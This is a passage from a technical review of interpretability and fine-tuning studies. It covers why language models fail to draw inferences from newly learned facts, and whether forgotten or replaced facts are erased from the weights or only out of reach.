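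Yao and colleagues found that similar concepts interfere with each other when a model learns several at once and has to keep them apart. This does not contradict the results of Ou and colleagues, who attached new facts to names the models already knew and found related facts easier to learn.

The kind of knowledge learned first also mattered. Learning the concepts' categories before their synonyms and antonyms raised the correct answers' scores (logits) by 64% compared with training on biographies first. The percentage means little, because adding 10 to every token's logit would reduce it without changing the model's probabilities. Part of the benefit may also come from the model having already seen the concepts' invented names, which the biographies did not contain.

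### Facts that a fine-tuned model can't use

None of these experiments tested whether the model could draw an inference from a new fact. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) propose in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* that this requires the weights that store the fact to work together with components that learned how to use such facts in pretraining. For example, to infer from "John lives in Tokyo" that people where John lives speak Japanese, a model has to retrieve "Tokyo" when it processes John's name and pass it on to components that can find the language spoken there. If fine-tuning only makes "Tokyo" more likely after "John lives in", the model can repeat the sentence but can't draw the inference.

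In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models that fail in this way. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about biomedical and academic facts. Before fine-tuning, the models answered at most 6% of a sample of these questions.

In one example, the model learns that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The chained test question asks which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos. The question doesn't mention IGFBP3, so the model has to recall the gene to reach the answer, mecasermin. A second type of question asks what two things have in common, such as which protein is a carrier for two given drugs.

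After fine-tuning on 1,000 biomedical facts, the models answered about 99% of the original questions but only 8% to 18% of the chained ones. They answered 77% to 87% of the questions about common properties. The common-property questions are a weaker test of inference, because the model has already memorised the right answer for each drug separately.

Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only the facts needed for one question at a time. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the models answered 30% to 33% of the chained questions correctly after 30 epochs. Training all the weights gave 30% to 61%. In the runs that succeeded, the chained answer became reliable about two to six epochs after the model had memorised the facts. This delay is somewhat exaggerated, because a single success counted as memorisation, whereas the chained answer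 had to stay correct for ten epochs in a row.

### Copying a vector to another layer

To find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the model, Dai and colleagues used what they call self-patching:

1. Run the chained question through the fine-tuned model, and save the vector at "embryo" in every layer.
2. Run the question again, but at one layer replace the vector at "embryo" with the one saved from a different layer.
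3. Let the remaining layers run, and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

Self-patching moves only activations from the model's run on the failed question, so unlike ordinary activation patching, it doesn't need a run that gives the right answer.

Dai and colleagues counted a question as recovered if at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The table gives the results for biomedical facts in the Qwen models. It also includes a test in which the model wrote out its reasoning, and a control that inserted a vector from an unrelated question.

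| Model | Original questions | Chained questions | With written reasoning | With an unrelated vector | With the best self-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Self-patching raised the Llama models' accuracy on the same kind of question from 10–18% to 32–46%. For academic facts, it raised accuracy across all six models from 5–8% to 18–31%.

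However, the comparison with unrelated vectors is unfair. The 3B model has 36 layers, so self-patching allows 1,260 attempts to find the right answer by moving a vector to a different layer. The control always inserted the unrelated vector into the layer it came from, which allows only 36 attempts. It recovered about 8% of the questions that the 3B model had failed, compared with 48% for self-patching. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 1,260 unrelated patches would recover 94%. The real figure is probably much lower, since neighbouring layers give similar results, but this control can't show how much of the 48% is luck.

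Other results suggest that patching doesn't succeed only by luck. In about 500 runs where Qwen 2.5 7B had memorised the facts but failed the chained question, patching at the entity recovered 64% of the answers, compared with 14% at a random position in the prompt. Successful patches also tended to copy vectors from early or late layers into middle ones. Mostly the same pairs of layers worked when Dai and colleagues took the vector from one of the original questions instead of the chained one (correlation 0.80).

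The timing of retrieval plausibly explains why late vectors work. When the model answers "Which drug targets IGFBP3?", the gene's name is in the prompt, so the lower and middle layers can look up the drug. In the chained question, the model may retrieve IGFBP3 only in a late layer, after the layers that could have used it. Copying the vector back to a middle layer lets those layers use it.

It is less clear why early vectors help. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the model also stores the fact in early layers. But a vector that skips several layers lacks whatever those layers would have added, so the patch may work by removing something harmful. As with causal tracing, a successful patch doesn't necessarily show where the weights store the fact.

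The researchers repeated the scan during fine-tuning on single questions. Of these runs, 26 with Llama 8B and 43 with Qwen 7B eventually succeeded. When the model had just memorised the facts, at least one patch fully restored the answer in 73% of these successful Llama runs and 63% of the Qwen runs, whereas the unpatched model answered correctly in only 12% and 5%. In later epochs, patching worked for more pairs of layers, until the model no longer needed a patch. In the failed runs, some patches worked, but the unpatched model never answered reliably. Dai and colleagues suggest that training stops making useful changes once the model has memorised the facts, because the loss is then close to zero.

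### Training layers to agree

If the information arrives too late, fine-tuning should work better when it forces the information to appear earlier. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the training loss:

‖*h*_middle − *h*_late‖² / ‖*h*_late‖²

Here *h*_middle and *h*_late are the vectors at the entity's name halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model. The gradient moves only the middle vector, towards the late one. The model trains on single facts as before, and the researchers test it without patching.

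Accuracy on chained questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen 1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen 3B. The gains were smaller in the Llama models, from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%. Accuracy on the original questions changed by less than 2 percentage points. Chained accuracy improved in all 12 pairs of runs with the same random seed, which is the strongest evidence in the study that the relation between layers matters. The models still failed more than 80% of the chained questions.

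The pilot experiments on Qwen 3B raise doubts about the explanation. Plain fine-tuning gave 10.2%. Pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave 15.3%, as the explanation predicts, but pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 15.9%, even though this doesn't move late information to an earlier layer. Both make the layers more alike, but that didn't always help. Pulling layer 18 towards layer 9 destroyed the model's memory of the facts, and aligning two late layers gave only 11.7%. Applying the loss to the tokens just before the name had no effect, so the benefit does depend on changing the entity's vector.

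### Linear structure before fine-tuning

The form in which the model represents a fact may matter as much as the layer. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied this with facts that models already knew from pretraining. They asked which of these facts a model can build on when it learns something new:

1. Choose a relation the model knows, such as the continent of a place.
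2. Assign a random animal to each answer, for example a crab to Europe and a zebra to Asia.
3. Fine-tune the model on statements that, in an invented novel, the emblem of Italy shows a crab, without mentioning continents.
4. Ask for the animals of other places, such as Munich, using a new wording.

The model can answer correctly for Munich only if it learns that the animal depends on the continent. This inference differs from the one in the chained questions because the training text never states the rule, so the model has to guess it from examples.

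Mehri and Schütze did this for 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. After they trained all the weights for 20 epochs, every model had perfect accuracy on the places and other subjects in the training set, but accuracy on new subjects varied widely between relations.

To explain the differences, they measured two properties of each relation before fine-tuning. Recall is how well the model could already answer questions about the original relation. Pre-linearity is how well a linear probe could decode the original answer from the vector at the subject's name. They reduced each vector to 16 dimensions, tested the probe on names it hadn't been fitted to, and subtracted from its accuracy the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. They fitted and tested the probe without any of the subjects they later used to test the fine-tuned model.

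The table shows the range of correlations with accuracy on new subjects across the 11 models.

| Property before fine-tuning | Correlation by itself | After controlling for the other property |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-linearity | 0.87–0.92 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63–0.74 | 0.40–0.58 |

Pre-linearity still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 when Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appeared in a large text corpus. For one model, they replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. Repeating the random assignment of labels also made little difference.

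The probe also helped explain the models' mistakes. Suppose a fine-tuned model assigns Munich the zebra, which corresponds to Asia. Mehri and Schütze checked whether Asia was among the probe's three highest-ranked continents for Munich. They attributed 21.5% of all errors to the probe's top three answers, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. For the original model's top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. Most errors therefore had some other explanation, but the probe accounted for more of them than the original model's answers did.

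These results are all correlational, because Mehri and Schütze did not change how linear a relation was. One possible common cause is how often a subject and its answer appear together in the pretraining text, which Merullo and colleagues linked to linearity. Mehri and Schütze controlled only for the subject's frequency.

The two measures are also similar, since the probe learns to sort names into groups from a limited number of examples, and fine-tuning teaches the model to sort the same names into the same groups under new labels. If some groups are easier to learn than others, both will do well on them, whether or not the linear form is the reason. Still, the result shows that a model's ability to recall a fact is a poor guide to whether it can build on that fact.

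### Wrong place, wrong form or no route

These studies suggest three reasons why the model in the opening example can't name Voss's country. "Lyon" may become available in the wrong layer, it may be available in a form that later layers can't read, or the model may lack components that can carry out the second step in this kind of question.

Dai and colleagues favour the first explanation, and their case is stronger because they intervened in both the model's activations and its training. But copying a vector to another layer also creates a route that the model didn't have, so a successful patch doesn't show whether the fact was in the wrong layer or the model lacked a route for using it. Even with the best patch for each question, the model still answered 46% to 68% of the biomedical chained questions incorrectly, so the layer can't be the only problem unless the right patch involves other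 tokens too.

Mehri and Schütze's correlations and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with varied biographies both fit the second explanation. The experiment is closer to a causal test, but varying the text changed the model in many ways at once, so the better form may not have caused the difference.

The following experiment could separate the three:

1. Take the vector for "Lyon" from an early layer of another prompt, before the model has looked up the country. Insert it at Voss's name in a middle layer of the question about her country. If the model can't answer "France" at any middle layer, it probably lacks a route for the second step.
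2. If it can, insert Voss's own vector from a different layer. Choose the two layers using other invented people, and compare the result with another person's vector moved between the same layers. If only Voss's own vector works, the information was in the wrong place.
3. If it doesn't work, use other people to fit a linear map from the vector at a person's name to the vector for their birth city, then apply it to Voss. If the model now answers correctly, the information was there in the wrong form.

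Researchers have to test the map on cities they didn't use to fit it, because otherwise the map itself could supply the city. If the first step succeeds but the other two fail, the vector at Voss's name may not contain "Lyon". The model would then have tied the city to the wording of the training sentence, and could repeat the fact only when a prompt is similar enough to that sentence.

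## Whether forgotten and replaced facts are erased or out of reach

Training a model on new facts can make it stop giving old answers, either by accident or on purpose. A model trained on text about invented people may stop naming the capital of France, even though the text never mentions France. Developers may also replace an answer deliberately, for example by training a model that names Jeff Bezos as Amazon's chief executive to name Andy Jassy instead. In both cases the old answer disappears from the output, but the weights may still contain it.

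### What each explanation predicts

A fact is erased if nothing in the updated weights favours the right answer over equally plausible ones. It is out of reach if the weights still favour the right answer but the model no longer gives it when asked. For a fact lost while the model learned unrelated ones, the two explanations predict different results:

| Test | If the fact is erased | If the fact is out of reach |
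|---|---|---|
| Probe the updated model for the old answer | No better than guessing from the name | Better than guessing |
| Copy an internal state to another layer of the updated model | The answer returns no more often than by chance | The answer can return |
| Retrain on a few of the lost facts | Each takes as long to learn as a new fact, and the others stay lost | They return quickly, and others return with them |
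| Undo a small part of the weight change | Each fact needs its own correction | One correction brings back many facts |

Patching has to use states from the updated model, because a state copied from the original model could carry the old fact. Undoing the whole weight change is uninformative, because it restores the original model whether the update erased the fact or only put it out of reach.

When a new answer has replaced the old one, the two compete, so the tests should compare the old answer with a third name. If "Bezos" is only out of reach, a probe should favour "Bezos" over other executives even while the model answers "Jassy". Disabling the states that carry "Jassy" should bring back "Bezos" rather than a third name, and the model should relearn "Bezos" faster than it learns a third name. Undoing part of the change should also restore the old answers to questions that were not used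 to choose that part. If "Bezos" is erased, it should have no advantage over a third name in any of these tests.

### Unknown facts and hallucination

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on facts they don't know start to get questions wrong that they used to answer correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduce this finding in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, and call these errors hallucinations. To separate known from unknown facts, they asked the model each question 20 times with different example questions in the prompt, and kept only the facts it always or never got right. Then they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other known facts.

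Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained no unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

Training only the feed-forward layers caused the same damage as training the whole model. Training only the attention layers left held-out accuracy at 93%, which seems to fit Zucchet and colleagues' conclusion that the damage is mainly in the feed-forward layers. But the model learned just 1% of the unknown facts this way, so the comparison can't show what happens when attention layers do store new facts.

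Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Behaviour: fine-tuning teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The damage should then be the same whatever the new facts are about.
- Capacity: new facts displace old ones because space is limited. The damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts broadly.
- Overlap: the model represents new subjects much like old ones, so updates for one affect the other. The damage should depend on how similar the subjects are.

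To separate the effect of the names from the effect of the number of places, the researchers varied the two independently while teaching the model which countries invented places are in. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in every condition. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points from its peak with a million places whose names resembled real ones, but never by more than 4 points with random identifiers.

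They also replaced one or two parts of each invented name with pieces of identifiers and measured how similar the original model's vectors for these names were to its vectors for real cities. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
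| Name with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is good evidence that overlap matters, but it doesn't fully rule out the other two explanations. With at most about 200 countries to choose from, a million facts amount to less than eight million bits, which is very little for a model with 1.5 billion weights. The experiment therefore may not have come near a capacity limit. The model could also have learned to answer "Greece" for anything that looks like a city, which would affect Milan more than a habit learned from identifiers would.

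Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of overlap with an associative memory like the one Nichani and colleagues analyse. A training step on a new fact changes the scores for an old subject in proportion to the overlap between the two subjects' vectors. In their approximation, an old fact becomes more likely to be lost as this ratio falls:

*m* / (*η* √(*S*/*d*)), with *S* = *M* × average squared overlap

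Here *m* is the right answer's lead over the strongest competing answer before fine-tuning, *η* is the learning rate, *d* is the length of the vectors and *M* is the number of new facts.

The formula predicts the order of the four rows in the table, but if the measured cosines are the relevant overlap, it fails when the number of facts differs. A million identifiers with an average cosine of 0.45 give an *S* of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places give at most 10,000. The formula therefore predicts that the identifiers do more damage, but they did less. The relevant overlap may be much smaller than these cosines, and Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the formula predicts orderings.

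Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting with self-distillation, which penalises the model for changing its output probabilities relative to an earlier copy of itself. Held-out accuracy then fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights did not help unless the penalty was strong enough to impair learning. Self-distillation also stopped most of the drift in the middle-layer vectors of old subjects. But a vector can drift without losing its information, and they accept that some of the forgetting may be impaired recall.

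### A loss that reverses itself

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe a case where old facts return by themselves. They trained an eight-layer transformer on biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people. They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as hometown, in half and gave each group answers from a different half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

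Accuracy on the first group collapsed to 12%, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly declined. The new biographies contained nothing about the first group, so the recovered answers must have come from what was left in the weights. When the new people's answers came from both halves, accuracy on both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

At the lowest point, the model still ranked the right answer first within the first group's half for 86% of the facts. Suppose a person's true hometown scores 10, the next-highest town in that half scores 6, and the highest town in the other half scores 5. If fine-tuning adds 6 to the score of every town in the other half, the highest of them now scores 11 and becomes the model's top answer, but the true hometown still ranks first in its own half.

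Questions about hometowns share most of their wording, so their internal vectors have much in common. Early in fine-tuning, nearly every update favours towns in the second half and pushes all these vectors in the same direction. In a simplified model, Palit and colleagues derive when this shared shift grows. If *s* is its length, its rate of change has the same sign as

*σ g*_shared − *s g*_own

where *σ* is the length of the part of a vector that is specific to one new person. The two *g* terms measure how strongly the shared shift and this specific part favour the right answer over the model's current prediction.

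At first, the model is confidently wrong about the new people, so *g*_own is negative and the shift grows. Normalisation fixes the vector's total length, so a larger shift makes the specific part smaller. This helps while the specific part is misleading. Once the model has learned about the individuals, *g*_own is positive and training shrinks the shift, which makes the old facts readable again. Without normalisation, the simplified model never recovered the old facts.

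The shift also accounts for the collapse in the transformer. Subtracting the average change in scores across the first group's facts about an attribute removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The same was true of a version with feed-forward layers, where accuracy had fallen to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%. There, restoring the original feed-forward weights removed 46% of the shift, and restoring the attention weights that determine what information the heads carry removed 47%, so feed-forward layers aren't the only source of this kind of damage.

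### Removing one direction from each weight update

Palit and colleagues then tracked 422 real facts in a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with random attributes, such as employers and cities, or on real products whose manufacturers it couldn't predict. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

Recall of the old facts first rose from 0.87 to about 0.93. The gain came entirely from facts for which the model already ranked the right answer first among the possible answers, but gave a higher probability to a continuation that wasn't one of them. These facts had been out of reach before the experiment began, and the model could recall them once fine-tuning had trained it to continue with an answer.

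Recall then fell. To test whether a shared shift caused the drop, the researchers subtracted each weight matrix's original values from its current ones, removed the top singular direction of the difference (the single pattern that accounts for the largest share of the change), and tested the edited model. The removed pattern held about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. As a control, they removed a random pattern of the same size.

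| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Invented people | 400 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Real products | 80 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Real products | 400 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

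The edit also removed some of what the model had just learned, so it might simply have returned the model to an earlier point in training. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing edited and unedited models with the same accuracy on the new facts. At 34% accuracy on the product facts, for example, the model recalled 88% of the old facts with the edit and 73% without it.

The random control is weak, because a random pattern in such large matrices hardly affects anything. Removing the second-largest direction would be a better comparison. Calculating the update also requires the original weights, so the edit restores a little of the original model. Still, one small correction per matrix brought back many different facts, as we would expect if they were out of reach rather than erased.

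Training alone reversed the collapse only when the new facts were about invented people. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift still helps with the new facts and training does not undo it. However, the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

This explanation may not account for much of the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues found. They used real countries as the new answers, so old and new facts could share answers. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, old facts that shared answers with new ones declined slowly, and in the simplified model, removing the shared shift barely helped such facts.

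### Retraining on a few facts

If facts are only out of reach, training on a few of them should bring back others. According to Palit and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues (2025) showed that brief training on a few old examples can undo forgetting. When training a simplified model, Palit and colleagues mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into every batch and tested the model on the rest. The lowest accuracy on these rose from 17% to 50%, but the final accuracy rose only from 54% to 62%. Training on some facts thus protected the others much more from the shared shift than from the slow decline.

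In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) show that a small amount of training can make stored facts accessible. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B invented facts with a meaningless token in place of the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned the model on half of the facts with an ordinary prompt about the relation, such as a question about someone's mother.

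After one pass, the average probability of the right answer for the other half rose from 0.18 to 0.79 with the same prompt. The second stage did not include those answers, so the model must have stored them during the first stage. These facts had never been forgotten, but a test of relearning should likewise measure facts left out of the retraining, because a model that improves only on the facts in the retraining may be learning them again.

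### Twenty facts written one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence. For each fact, they trained the model either on one statement in two fixed formats or on 24 varied examples. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about earlier facts when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples.

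In another experiment, they taught the model one fact and then ten others, changing the type of training data for each stage separately. Accuracy on the first fact was 8% to 9% when the later facts came as repeated statements and 44% to 48% when they came as varied examples. The type of data used to teach the first fact made no clear difference. But repeated statements also changed the weights more, so the size of the later updates may matter more than their variety.

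The researchers then looked at 54 cases where the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but later failed every question about it. Learning the fact had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it, and a median of 69% of this gain remained. Of the wrong answers, 69% contained something from a fact learned later. Both results suggest that later facts displace earlier ones from the output without erasing them.

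O'Neill and colleagues call their evidence indirect because it relies on one sentence per fact and they didn't show that the answers could be recovered. A model can also assign a higher probability to a sentence such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C" because it has learned the name or the style. Comparing the sentence with a version that says "heated above" would show whether the model still assigns a higher probability to the original fact.

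Some failures may have little to do with memory. After training on twenty facts with varied examples, the model scored 62% on an unrelated benchmark, down from 81%. Its accuracy in using new facts supplied in the prompt also fell, from 83% to 74%.

### Faded features and misaligned readouts

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar distinction for features. A feature's vector can rotate or shrink when a network learns something new. In readout misalignment, a form of lost access, later layers still read the old direction and miss the information, but adjusting those layers can recover it.

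A feature can also lose capacity, meaning that it becomes harder to separate from other features. Masip and colleagues measure capacity as the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself, the same quantity that Ge and colleagues calculated for Pythia's features. With only two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the first has a capacity of 0.74. If it shrinks to (0.5, 0), its capacity drops to 0.41, because the other feature now interferes more. Masip and colleagues argue that later layers can't undo such a loss. A feature with low capacity is harder to read but still present, and in their account it disappears completely only when its length reaches zero.

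Masip and colleagues tried this approach on a vision model that learned five image-classification tasks in sequence, using a crosscoder to follow its features. They built new classifiers from the features' current directions, which should have restored performance if misalignment were the main problem. Accuracy recovered for the first task but only slightly for the others, which suggests that fading mattered more. They consider the result preliminary. Image classes may also behave differently from facts in a language model.

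### Old answers after an update

Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, measured how often replaced answers come back. They compared four ways of updating facts:

- LoRA fine-tuning simply trains on the new answers.
- MEMIT edits the model's weights directly.
- F-Learning makes the model forget the old answers before it learns the new ones.
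- CoRSA, their own method, trains the model to prefer the new answer to the old one and favours solutions that small changes in the weights don't disturb.

All four gave the new answer to 97% or 98% of the prompts used for the update. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B still gave the old answer to reworded prompts from three datasets. The last column shows how often seemingly replaced answers returned when the researchers updated the model on CounterFact and then on MQuAKE.

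| Method | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | Returned after a second update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 17.1% |
| MEMIT | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| F-Learning | 7.1% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| CoRSA | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 7.7% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, old answers returned less often, from 3.7% with CoRSA to 11.5% with LoRA.

An old answer that returns after training on other facts is unlikely to have been erased. But some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since a person's name often suggests a nationality or native language. Comparing how often the model gives the old answer with how often it gives an equally plausible third answer would show how many are guesses. With LoRA, the old answer's survival is unsurprising, because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and only adds matrices to them.

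The old answer's absence is no proof of erasure either. With LoRA on CounterFact, Qwen gave the new answer to 25% of reworded prompts and the old one to 10%, so about 65% of its responses contained neither. CoRSA's low rates may also reflect stronger suppression. It increases the margin

*m* = log *p*(new answer) − log *p*(old answer)

At a margin of 3 nats, the new answer is 20 times as likely as the old one. If a later update lowers the margin by 4 nats, to −1, the old answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the new one. A larger margin therefore makes the old answer less likely to return, whether or not the old fact is still stored.

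Nguyen and colleagues measured only the models' answers. O'Neill and colleagues cite two studies that looked inside models. Patil and colleagues (2024) recovered supposedly deleted facts from hidden states or by rewording questions. Holmov and colleagues (2026) masked less than 10% of the edited weights and reversed over 70% of edits they had not used to find the mask. The edits were made with MEMIT and with ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues developed alongside causal tracing. The reversals show that the old answers survived in the remaining weights if masking only switches weights off. If masking instead restores the weights' original values, those values could have brought the answers back.

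### Sudden drops and slow declines

The evidence that forgotten facts are out of reach rather than erased is strongest when many facts disappear at once while the model learns facts with different answers. Palit and colleagues saw such facts return without retraining, and also restored many of them with a single correction to each matrix. There is good evidence that some replaced answers survive fine-tuning and editing, but most did not return in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The answers that did not return may have been erased or may still be suppressed.

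The slow decline is the best candidate for erasure. Palit and colleagues attribute it to many small changes that affect each fact differently, and training on the new facts does not reverse them. But the evidence for erasure is still that these facts fail to return. In their transformer, 83% of the first group's facts still had the right answer ranked first within its half after 500 steps of fine-tuning, so the model had kept much of the information. To show that a particular fact is gone, researchers would have to find that a probe does no better than guessing and that the model takes as long to relearn the fact as to learn a comparable new one.
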